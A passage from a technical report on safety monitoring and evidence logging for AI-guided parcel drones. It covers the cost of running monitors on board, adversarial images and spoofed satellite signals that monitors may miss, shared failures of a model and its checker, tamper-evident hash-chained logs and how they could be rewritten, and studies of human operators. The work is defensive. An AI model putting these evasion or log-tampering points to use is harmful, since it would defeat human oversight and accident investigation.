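*SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a simulated chase between two drones. Used without the rest of the design, the safety check made flights safer but lowered the rate of successful missions. The paper's main safety score is the share of time steps in which the drone is not in danger. This can make flights look safer than they are, since a 1,000-step chase with one collision still scores 99.9%. The paper therefore also reports the share of chases with no dangerous step, which is more useful for judging the risk to people below.

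A language model can also supply the rules for a conventional planner. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), a small model of 0.5 billion parameters sets how much room the planner leaves around people and objects near a landing spot. In an open field with someone walking unpredictably, a planner that avoided obstacles based only on their shape landed successfully in 34% of 50 trials, meaning that the drone touched down within half a metre of its target and stayed at least one metre from the person. Adding the language model by itself reduced this to 6%, because its invented or badly formatted answers destabilised the planner. Success rose to 96% when the researchers gave the model relevant reference text and restricted its answers to a fixed format.

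This is a large improvement on a task very similar to the parcel drone's. However, the score gives equal weight to two different failures, landing 60 centimetres from the target and coming too close to the person. Two failures in 50 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate above 10%. The full system succeeded in 74% of the trials in the study's urban setting and 80% in its forest setting.

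### The cost of running a monitor on board

A monitor needs processing time and memory on a computer that already runs the model. Lee calculates how severe these limits can be on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. It has 8 gigabytes of memory and can read 68 gigabytes a second in its original version. A language model with 3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all of it for each step of the calculation:

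6 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.088 seconds a step

A speed command with four numbers takes at least four steps, or 0.35 seconds. A sequence of 16 such commands takes at least 5.6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres a second travels 28 metres. This computer could not run a second model of the same size to monitor the first, because the two together would need 12 gigabytes.

Simple rules take much less time to run. Ramos Silva and Burke measured a median of 0.12 milliseconds for all the checks on a command, while a complete exchange between the language model's software and the server typically took 211 or 377 milliseconds, depending on the autopilot. In Lee's experiments, updating the shield's memory of obstacles took no more than about 3 milliseconds for 95% of frames. The vision models of Valentin and colleagues processed 30 to 60 pictures a second.

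Ramos Silva and Burke timed their checks on a server, Lee used a data-centre graphics processor, and Valentin and colleagues used a laptop, none of which a small drone would carry. At 30 frames a second, the drone has 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the onboard computer were ten times slower than Lee's processor, the obstacle memory alone would take about 30 of those 33 milliseconds. The developer would then have to lower the frame rate or leave out part of the monitor, and repeat the tests either way.

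Memory and heat can also make timing less predictable. A monitor that usually finishes in 5 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200 may pass a test of average speed and still respond too late to stop the drone. The useful measurement is therefore the monitor's longest delay while the perception model, the planner and the recorder are all running on the vehicle's own hardware.

### Manipulated sensor input

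In all these tests, the faults came from chance, damage or simple changes made by the researchers. An attacker, however, can choose the input that a drone's monitors are least likely to detect. Dario and colleagues name such attacks as a known cause of errors on pictures that look normal, since an attacker can alter a picture too slightly for a person to see, but their experiment did not include any. An out-of-distribution monitor that measures brightness and edges would have little chance of detecting such a change, because it would barely affect those measurements.

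False satellite signals create a similar difficulty. Kabaoglu and Sariel list manipulated position data as a possible cause of global position errors, and their flights show how a detector can recognise some of these errors. A sudden jump in position is physically implausible if the drone has not tilted or accelerated. A false position that moves gradually is harder to distinguish from ordinary sensor drift. Their dataset consists of naturally occurring faults, so a good result on it would be weak evidence that a detector can protect against an attacker.

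A second kind of sensor helps only if the attacker cannot control it too. It also does not help if the software gives one source so much weight that it discards the other, as the estimator did with the real change in height.

### Failures that no one thought to test

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the kinds of failures included in the test. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote 29 hostile or mistaken commands to test their server, and it handled all of them as intended. They conclude only that "the guard behaved as specified on every case we could think to pose".

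Their own software had an error that was easy to overlook. The server was supposed to act when the battery fell to 25%, and again at 10%. According to its documentation, a software library reported the charge as a fraction, so the thresholds were 0.25 and 0.10. With one autopilot, the library instead reported a percentage, and a battery at 77% appeared as 77.0. The check ran normally, but the charge would have had to fall below 0.25% to trigger the first warning, and the drone would have fallen before then. They found and corrected the mistake, but a test with invented battery values between 0 and 1 would have missed it.

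More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Developers can ask people who did not build the system to design the tests, and they can collect faults from ordinary flights, as Kabaoglu and Sariel did. Both methods find failures that the developers would not have imagined, but neither measures how often the remaining failures occur.

A shared cause is more dangerous because it can disable the monitor just when the model is failing. In Dario and colleagues' experiment with damaged pictures, for example, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures with the strongest noise, and the output monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. That monitor uses values from inside the model, so the noise affected both. The out-of-distribution monitor, which examines the picture separately, caught every error.

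Valentin and colleagues describe the same limit for their geometric check, which detects an error in one corner because it conflicts with the other corners. If all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, they fit a real runway seen from a slightly different position, and the check finds no conflict however large the error is. A faulty camera mount that tilts the whole picture could cause such an error.

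A planner and its checker can also fail for the same reason. In *As You Wish* (2026), one language model writes the mission plan, another writes formal rules for it, and a verification step checks the plan against those rules without human review. The check can be mathematically correct and still approve a bad plan if both models misunderstand the instruction in the same way, which may well happen when the instruction is ambiguous and the models have similar training data.

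Synergistic Simplex excludes software links between a function and its monitor, but this does not remove these shared causes of failure. Engineers therefore have to create each cause deliberately and count how often the function and its monitor fail together. For the parcel drone, they would place a dummy on the mat in fog, low sun and heavy shade, and record how often the camera and the lidar both miss it.

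## Onboard logs as evidence

When engineers test a delivery drone by putting a dummy on the landing mat, they know the mat is occupied. After a real delivery injures a child, an investigator has to work out what the perception model received and why the drone released the parcel, using the child's injuries, the parcel and whatever data the drone stored.

A log can satisfy the law without explaining why a system failed. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard of May 2026 on logging for AI systems, says that traceability under Article 12 of the AI Act means the logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A drone that fails to detect a child may meet both conditions, so explaining the failure requires a more detailed record.

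### What a record must hold

The table lists what an investigator would need from the parcel drone and compares it with the default flight logs of PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot.

| Item | Example from one delivery | In a default PX4 or ArduPilot log? |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | 14:03:07.2, on a clock that both onboard computers share | Flight controller's time only |
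| Sensor data, or a reference to it | The picture of the mat, or its file number | Motion, position and battery readings, but no pictures |
| Model and settings version | Model 4.2, hazard threshold 0.5 | Autopilot software and settings, but not the model's |
| Output with confidence | "Pad clear", 0.97 | No |
| Monitor verdict | Lidar found nothing taller than 15 centimetres | Only the autopilot's own checks |
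| Command sent | Descend to 5 metres | Yes, as the target the flight controller received |
| Action taken | Measured height and motor outputs | Yes |
| Operator messages | "Hold", sent at 14:03:11 | Commands to the autopilot, but not speech or the operator's screen |
| Outside data received | Wind report and airspace notice, with arrival times | Satellite positions, but not reports sent to the companion computer |

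The default logs are good evidence of how the drone flew. Kabaoglu and Sariel's experts could tell from PX4 logs that an estimator had rejected a real change in height, because the logs held both the sensor readings and the estimate. But the default logs do not show why the companion computer commanded the drone to descend to the mat. An optional PX4 setting adds data such as distances to obstacles, but not the camera images or the perception model's outputs.

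A developer therefore has to add a recorder to the companion computer and match its entries to the flight controller's. For example, if the companion computer logs "obstructed" at 14:03:07.4 and the flight controller logs the parcel's release at 14:03:07.2, the warning seems to have come too late. But if the companion computer's clock was 0.3 seconds fast, the warning came first and the drone released the parcel anyway. The developer would correct these two faults in different parts of the software.

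CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft of an international standard on AI logging, addresses this problem. It calls for timestamps accurate enough for the type of event and, where feasible, entries in the same order as the events. It also requires the logging system to link related entries where this is needed to manage risk. On the parcel drone, each picture could have a number that is repeated in the log entries for the model's output, the monitor's check and the resulting command.

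What the drone does depends on its settings as well as the model. If the model gives the child a hazard score of 0.55, the drone waits if its threshold is 0.5 and delivers if its threshold is 0.6. An investigator who knows only the model's version cannot tell whether the drone should have waited or delivered.

Outside data is easy to overlook because it comes from another organisation. The Czech news site volny.centrum.cz summarises lawyer Richard Ryan's analysis of a British proposal for drone traffic services. The UK Civil Aviation Authority closed its consultation on the proposal on 30 November 2026. An operator may have no independent way to check the airspace information it buys. After an accident, investigators need to establish what information arrived, when, and whether it was correct at that moment. The drone's log can show the first two, but investigators need records from the supplier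 or another source to establish the third.

### How much data the drone produces

Pictures take up nearly all the space. A full-HD picture has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and an uncompressed colour picture uses three bytes for each pixel. Four cameras at 30 frames a second therefore produce:

4 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 746 megabytes a second

In a 30-minute flight, this comes to about 1.3 terabytes. A list of what the model detected is far smaller. If the model reports 50 objects in every frame of one 30-frame-a-second stream, and each takes 64 bytes, the list grows by:

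50 × 64 × 30 = 96 kilobytes a second

The list of detected objects takes up 173 megabytes for the flight, about 7,800 times less than the pictures. Each object's type, position, size and confidence score fit in 64 bytes. But if the model missed a child, no analysis of the list will find them. A developer can reduce this problem with little extra storage by also logging objects that scored below the threshold. The log would then include a child who scored 0.48, but not one the model didn't register at all.

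Video compression makes it practical to store the camera footage. At 8 megabits a second for each camera, a typical rate for full-HD video, four cameras record about 7.2 gigabytes in 30 minutes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Compression discards fine detail that a neural network may have used, though a person may not notice the loss.

The developer could also store exactly what the model received. Many object detectors shrink each picture before processing it, for example to 640 × 640 pixels. Without compression, one camera then produces about 37 megabytes a second, or 2.2 gigabytes for the last minute of a delivery. This seems a good compromise for the camera above the mat. The developer could keep compressed video from the other cameras and for the rest of the flight.

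### Buffers and triggers

A recorder can save space with a rolling buffer, which continually overwrites its oldest data with new data. When a specified event (a trigger) occurs, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and usually keeps recording for a few seconds.

Even a short buffer needs compression. Thirty seconds of raw video from four cameras takes 22 gigabytes, while the Jetson Orin Nano, the small robot computer that Lee used as an example, has 8 gigabytes of memory for everything it runs. Compression reduces the video to 120 megabytes.

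The buffer also has to be long enough to include the decision. Suppose the drone takes eight seconds to lower its parcel, and the trigger is a jolt on the line when the parcel hits something. A seven-second buffer would hold the video of the parcel coming down on the child, but it would have overwritten the picture the model based its answer "pad clear" on. A 30-second buffer would hold both.

Developers often set the recorder to save video only when the model raises an alarm, because that signal is readily available, but this discards the model's misses, which are the most important cases. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 deliveries and the mat is occupied at 20 of them. The model detects the obstruction 18 times and misses it twice. The recorder saves the 18 detections and neither miss. A reviewer of the saved videos will conclude that the model detected every occupied mat, although its true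 miss rate was 10%.

The same bias affects later versions of the model if the developer trains them on the saved videos, because these add only examples of what the model already recognises.

A better trigger uses information that does not come from the model, such as a sudden load on the winch line, an impact, a stop command from the operator, or a mismatch between the camera and lidar data. Each of these covers only some cases. The line may not jolt if a parcel lands softly on a blanket with a baby under it, and a neighbour's complaint may arrive a day after the recorder has overwritten the buffer.

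A developer can also save data without any trigger. Saving a random 1% of deliveries would give an unbiased sample for measuring error rates, but the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including either of the two misses. Saving one picture at the moment of every release is more useful, because someone can look up the right one when the complaint arrives. At half a megabyte each, 10,000 pictures take up 5 gigabytes.

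### The recorder in automated vehicles

Regulators have specified a recorder for automated cars in much more detail than for drones. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. The recorder adds a time-stamped entry when:

- the automated system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
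- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- a minimum-risk manoeuvre starts, such as a controlled stop
- the car detects a collision, or its separate crash recorder receives a trigger
- the automated system or the car has a severe failure

The entries include the reason where relevant, and the software version in use at the time must be identifiable. The timestamps have a resolution of one second, and a car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres in that time. If several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order.

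TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) to an aircraft's black box. The comparison slightly overstates what the DSSAD records. An aircraft's recorders store continuous measurements and voices, while the DSSAD logs only that certain events happened. Its entries can establish that a car was driving itself and began to brake, but not whether it had recognised a pedestrian.

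This partly reflects the recorder's purpose. According to UN discussion records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle-regulation documents, the responsible working group wanted the DSSAD mainly to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. The group accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability, but did not design the requirements for that purpose.

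In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation, No. 185, on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. UN News (2026) reports that these vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on the vehicles' performance after they enter service.

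An April 2026 correction to the draft proposed making pictures mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a recording window from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. For a car, the seven seconds before the event usually include the decision that led to a crash. They would not cover the parcel drone's eight-second delivery, so drone developers should not simply copy the number.

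Near misses are more difficult because they need a trigger other than a crash. The European Commission proposed one based on time to collision in November 2025, and associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers submitted a paper with their own position, according to the documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle approaches it:

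12 metres ÷ 8 metres a second = 1.5 seconds

A recorder could save its buffer whenever the time to collision falls below a set limit. But if the distance comes from the perception model, the car can't calculate a time to collision for an object the model has missed, so a near miss with that object wouldn't trigger a save. A separate calculation from radar or lidar data would reduce this weakness.

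The same working group decided that crash recorders should take measurements 10 times a second rather than twice, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Industry had objected to the extra burden, while regulators argued that reconstructing a crash required the detail. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 6.9 metres between measurements at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one. The group left near misses to a second phase, in which it must first clarify the concept and how it contributes to safety.

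### Draft standards for AI logs

The two draft standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, apply to AI in general and do not list the events that a drone should record. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the EU AI Act. Neither was finished by June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment.

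CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This will not automatically apply to a drone's flight software, which comes under aviation rules, but its developer can still use the draft to plan a logging system.

CEN's draft connects the amount of logging to the harm that could occur. The provider must decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose, then examine each hazardous situation it has identified. A table of "traceability levels" links the characteristics of these situations to additional requirements. The first characteristic is whether any of the possible harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm.

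A parcel that falls on a child can cause irreversible harm, so this rule would apply to the parcel drone. The rule sets no fixed number of days, which suits injuries whose effects appear slowly. But this makes it hard for the operator to choose a deletion date, since nobody knows in advance when the last claim will arrive. The six-month minimum in Article 19 of the AI Act is easier to apply, but it could expire before a family discovers a lasting injury.

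The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This definition allows a recorder to log missed detections. If the lidar finds an object on the mat, the perception model should soon report one too, and if it doesn't, the recorder can log the missing report as an event. This only works if the expectation comes from something other than the model.

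Providers must also keep reassessing which events to log because, according to CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is in operation. For example, an operator may begin deliveries near a playground and discover that trampolines confuse its fleet's model. It can then record more around trampolines, but it cannot recover the pictures it did not save earlier.

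Under ISO/IEC 24970, the logging system's technical documentation should justify the choice of events to log, the precision of timestamps, and the limits on storage and processing. It should also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. If the parcel drone stops recording at that point, it may fail to record an accident, and if it overwrites the oldest data, it may erase the record of the decision that caused the accident. A developer can avoid both problems by reserving protected space for each delivery before take-off.

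VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering and testing organisation, gives more detail on what the draft would have providers record, including the severity of an error, any retries, the fallback and the recovery. Much of this depends on the system detecting that something has gone wrong. A confident answer of "pad clear" for an occupied mat creates no error code, so a developer who records only errors would repeat the mistake of using the model's own alarm as a trigger.

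### Replaying a decision

If the log holds the model's input, an investigator can test whether the log is complete by running the same model on that input again and checking whether the output is the same. The investigator can then cover part of the image, change the threshold or try a newer model to find out what would have changed the output.

PX4 and ArduPilot already support something similar for conventional software. Developers can rerun the estimator on logged sensor data if the operator turned on the fuller logging this requires. Rerunning a learned perception model is harder for several reasons.

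Compression can change the input. Suppose the model gave the child a hazard score of 0.498 on the original picture, just below the threshold of 0.5, but gives 0.503 on the compressed copy. On replay, the model detects the child, and the investigator may wrongly suspect that the message was lost on its way to the flight controller.

The computer can also change the result, even when the picture and the model are identical. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can matter. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

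(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer cannot represent 100,000,001 exactly, so it rounds it to 100,000,000. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can differ between chips, software libraries or even repeated runs. The effect on a model's score is usually tiny, but it can reverse the answer when the score is close to the threshold. Investigators should therefore use the same type of computer and software as the drone, and compare the scores as well as the final answers.

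Some models also depend on earlier inputs. A model that tracks a child across several frames may produce a different result if the replay starts halfway through. If the drone skipped two frames because its computer was busy, the replay has to skip the same two. The log therefore needs the model's internal state at the start of the recording, or enough earlier frames to rebuild it. It also needs to show which frames the model processed.

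Ghazanfari and Wei's vision-language model presents a harder problem because it runs on an external service. The provider may update the model after the flight, and such models often generate text partly at random. The drone has to store the exact request and response because the response may not be reproducible.

A developer can measure how reliable replay is before any accident. During test flights, the drone stores the raw input, the compressed copy and the original answers. Engineers then replay both versions and count how often the answer changes. If none changes in 3,000 independent cases, the true rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Three thousand consecutive frames, or 100 seconds of video, would be much weaker evidence because they are not independent. The sample should also include many answers close to the threshold, where changes are most likely.

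Even an exact replay reproduces only the decision for the recorded input. If a newer model had told the drone to climb, the drone would have filmed the garden from higher up, and the log contains no such pictures. Results on recorded flights can therefore be misleading. Lee's first flight network did well on them but then failed every simulated mission. Engineers need a simulator or a new flight to test the consequences of a different decision.

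### How to detect changes to a log

An operator facing a lawsuit or an employee who ignored a warning has a reason to alter the log. Engineers can use a hash, a short number calculated from data, to detect such changes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any size. Even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another input with the same hash.

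The recorder calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes "obstructed" to "clear" in entry 500, its hash and every later hash change, so the altered entry no longer matches the recorded chain. But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate all the hashes from entry 500 onwards and produce a new, consistent chain.

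Two additions make it much harder to alter the log undetected. The recorder can sign the latest hash at regular intervals with a secret key held in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating one requires the secret key. The drone can also send the latest hash to a computer that the operator does not control. If someone later changes or deletes entries made before the hash was sent, the log will no longer match it. Entries made afterward are less well protected, and if the drone loses its link just before a crash, they will include the record of the crash itself.

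Hashing and signing the log adds little data. A frame with 50 detected objects of 64 bytes each takes up 3,200 bytes, and a 32-byte hash adds 1%. An Ed25519 signature, a common type, adds 64 bytes, and one signature a second would be enough for most purposes.

Hashing the log takes more processor time when it includes pictures. If a processor core can hash 200 megabytes a second, it would spend 2% of its time on four compressed video streams totaling 4 megabytes a second, but it could not keep up with 746 megabytes a second of raw video. Logging can slow down an AI system, according to CEN's draft, so a developer has to include the recorder in any timing test of the monitor. A recorder that delays the monitor by 50 milliseconds makes the drone slightly less safe.

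Hash chains, signatures and outside copies can prove that a log entry has not changed since the recorder signed it, provided that the key stayed secret, but they cannot prove that the entry was true. Some promoters claim too much for these methods. The VeritasChain Standards Organization combines them in a framework for AI decisions and plans a version for autonomous vehicles. In its press release, its founder says that people need "mathematical proof" instead of logs they have to trust.

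An unbroken chain of log entries can still be false or incomplete. If the drone receives a false satellite position, or its perception model classifies an occupied landing mat as clear, the recorder will preserve the error. The chain can also remain unbroken despite a camera fault, a wrong clock or a recorder programmed to omit embarrassing warnings. A break doesn't prove wrongdoing either, because crash damage can also corrupt an entry.

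An investigator needs other evidence to establish whether the log entries were true, such as a neighbour's doorbell footage, weather station readings, the airspace data supplier's records or marks on the ground. A gap in the entry numbers can reveal a deletion, and comparing the flight controller's log with the companion computer's may reveal an event that one of them failed to record.

### Saving the record from a crash

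A log also has to survive the accident. The impact may break the memory card, and lithium batteries can burn for minutes. Airliner recorders can withstand much worse, but they typically weigh several kilograms, more than many parcel drones can carry.

A crash often cuts a vehicle's power before it damages the recorder's storage. If the recorder holds new entries in working memory and writes them to permanent storage every five seconds, a sudden loss of power can erase up to the last five seconds before impact. Writing every half second reduces the loss to at most half a second, and a small capacitor can keep the recorder running long enough to finish writing. A recorder that has to save pictures for seven seconds after a trigger needs its own power supply for at least that long.

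For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the data to remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in UN crash tests. In February 2026, the UN working group on recorders agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

A drone can also transmit part of its record during flight. Sending the list of 50 objects per frame takes about 0.8 megabits per second, which an ordinary mobile connection can often carry, while four raw video streams would take about 6,000. The drone could send the model's outputs, the monitor's verdicts and an occasional compressed picture, and keep the rest on board. An investigator would then have some evidence even if the drone burned or sank, unless the loss of the link was part of the accident.

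### Custody, access and privacy

After a drone returns, people can lose or alter its record before anyone studies it. In Help Net Security's *Drone program compliance*, Nick Donarski, technology chief at the drone company RotorLab, describes common failures at US public agencies. Crews copy videos into unlabelled folders, keep flight hours in spreadsheets that anyone can edit, and do not note which battery the drone used. Months later, nobody can match the video to the flight data and the maintenance record.

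Donarski recommends calculating a SHA-256 hash as soon as the raw log reaches the agency's computer, then moving the file to storage that does not allow changes. A small agency can do this cheaply. But the hash can reveal only later changes, so it would not show that someone altered the memory card on the drive back to the station. If the recorder signs its entries during the flight, the agency can detect those earlier changes too. The agency still needs to note who removed the card, when, and who had it afterwards.

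Ground equipment also holds evidence, but many control stations are ordinary tablets that may copy coordinates and video details to outside cloud services without the pilot's knowledge. Donarski advises agencies to turn off these backups and keep the tablets off public Wi-Fi. An operator that wants copies of its log outside its own control, such as the hashes described above, would do better to choose who receives them.

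The developer may need the record to correct the model, an investigator to find the cause, and the child's family to make a claim. According to VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970, specified rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties must have permission, be able to protect the data, and delete it when they no longer need it. If the operator alone gives that permission, it can delay or refuse access to evidence against itself, as has happened after some crashes of automated cars.

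The record can harm people who had nothing to do with the delivery, because a camera that runs throughout the flight films gardens, windows and children playing outside. Donarski suggests that agencies adopt a policy of deleting video of the journey after 30 days if it is not evidence. Otherwise, someone can request the video under public-records law, and a clerk has to blur the private gardens by hand. For public accountability, he would publish each flight's date, purpose, general district and a two-hour window, but not its exact path.

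European rules on crash recorders for cars protect privacy by leaving information out. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the required data does not include the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, or the date and time. The remaining data is enough for studying how cars crash in general, but the parcel drone's log would need the location, date and time so that an investigator could match it to a particular garden and minute, and to the weather at the time.

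To protect people whose faces appear in stored pictures, a developer can encrypt the original, give the key only to a few authorised people and show everyone else a blurred copy. Blurring the original before storage would change the picture that the model received and could spoil a replay. The operator can later destroy the key, which makes the original unreadable. If the hash chain contains only the hash of the encrypted picture, reviewers can still check the rest of the log after the picture has gone.

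The deletion date is hard to choose. If the operator destroys every picture after 30 days and a family reports an injury on day 40, the log can still prove that a picture existed, but nobody can check whether the child was in it. The operator could delete the video of the journey after 30 days and keep the single picture from each release for longer, with stricter limits on access. This would keep the most useful evidence about the mat and expose far fewer of the neighbours.

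## Experiments with human operators

A stored picture of the landing mat helps only if someone looks at it and judges it correctly, and the same is true of live video, alarms and requests for approval during flight. To find out how well people do this, researchers test volunteers on simulated vehicles. They introduce faults or wrong advice and record what the volunteers notice, how long they take and when they defer to the machine.

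### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, studied how many robots one person can operate at once. The usual estimate of this number, the fan-out, also needs the interaction time, which is how long a person takes to get a robot working properly again:

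fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11. While one drone works alone, the operator has time to help ten others in turn.

This assumes that the drones need help one after another, at perfectly spaced intervals. In practice two may need it at once, and one of them has to wait. If the 300 and 30 seconds are averages and both times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), the operator's workload looks like this:

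| Drones | Share of the time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 33 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 64 seconds |

With 11 drones, the average wait for help is twice as long as the help itself. A drone that is lowering a parcel towards a child cannot wait for a minute, even though one hovering with a full battery could. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, this operator should have no more than eight drones.

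Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request involves 60 seconds of waiting, the estimate for the same drones falls from 11 to about 4 (300 ÷ 90 + 1). Waiting time includes time spent in a queue and the time before the operator realises that a drone needs help.

To measure these delays, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones on a mission against air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

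- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a timeline
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

After selecting a drone with a problem, participants took 82 seconds on average to send it a solution. Drones also waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because nobody had noticed their problems. In the busier session, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of waiting time. Including these delays in the calculation reduced the estimated number of drones per operator by 36% with automatic firing and by up to 67% with the other displays.

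Participants using the display that warned of busy periods unexpectedly became so absorbed in rearranging the future schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. Only three people used each display, so this is weak evidence about which display is best. The finding about unnoticed problems is stronger, because these problems accounted for a similar share of the delays with all four displays.

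Crandall (2009) argues that average neglect time and interaction time do not contain enough information to predict many important aspects of a vehicle's behaviour, and suggests modelling the two times as random processes. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time.

One person can supervise many more vehicles when the vehicles coordinate among themselves. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. A person who sends a whole group to search a street makes one decision for many robots. This does not help the operator of a parcel fleet much, because each delivery garden needs a separate decision.

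### How long a remote person takes to act

Researchers know most about takeover times for drivers sitting in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing something else, especially if it was mentally demanding.

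An operator can respond quickly without understanding the situation. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked back at the road and switched modes sooner, but situation awareness added little to the study's explanation of total takeover time.

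A remote operator starts with less of this awareness than a driver. The operator cannot feel the vehicle brake or hear the traffic, and has to work out which vehicle is calling, where it is and which way it is facing. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many control stations make this harder by splitting the information between camera feeds, instrument panels and flat maps. The operator then has to rotate the scene mentally to work out which command will produce the intended movement, given the drone's current orientation.

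*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared the monitoring of cars and drones. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three others converged on it at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. They used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. Participants reported lower awareness and a higher workload with the drone. The vest improved their awareness without adding to their workload, even with the screens off.

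The drone task also had 14 possible hazard positions at three heights, while the car task had eight on one level, so the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of watching an aircraft from the difficulty of watching more places. Participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research has linked such ratings more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. Faster or more accurate responses would be better evidence that the vest helps.

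When a problem needs a new plan, the 82 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell measured is a better guide to how long an operator needs than the few seconds a driver takes to grab the wheel. That figure excludes the time before the participant selected the drone. Neither figure applies to every situation, so a developer who gives a remote operator six seconds to stop a parcel has to show that six seconds are enough for that task, on that display, with the real video delay.

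### False alarms and misses change behaviour differently

An alarm should save time by showing the operator where to look. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested what happens when the alarm is sometimes wrong. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for small camouflaged objects on the ground, and monitored gauges for system failures. There were ten failures in all, each lasting 30 seconds.

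One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that always worked. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other three misses and one false alarm. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would happen.

| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
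| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges while not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground objects found while not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Both unreliable alarms were worse than no alarm when the pilots were busy. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and the groups with any of the three alarms did so faster than the group without one. A test with an attentive operator who had no other tasks would therefore have missed the harm.

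The researchers explain the results with two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduced compliance. Busy pilots who had learned to expect false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm. They then spent about seven more seconds checking whether the alarm was real.

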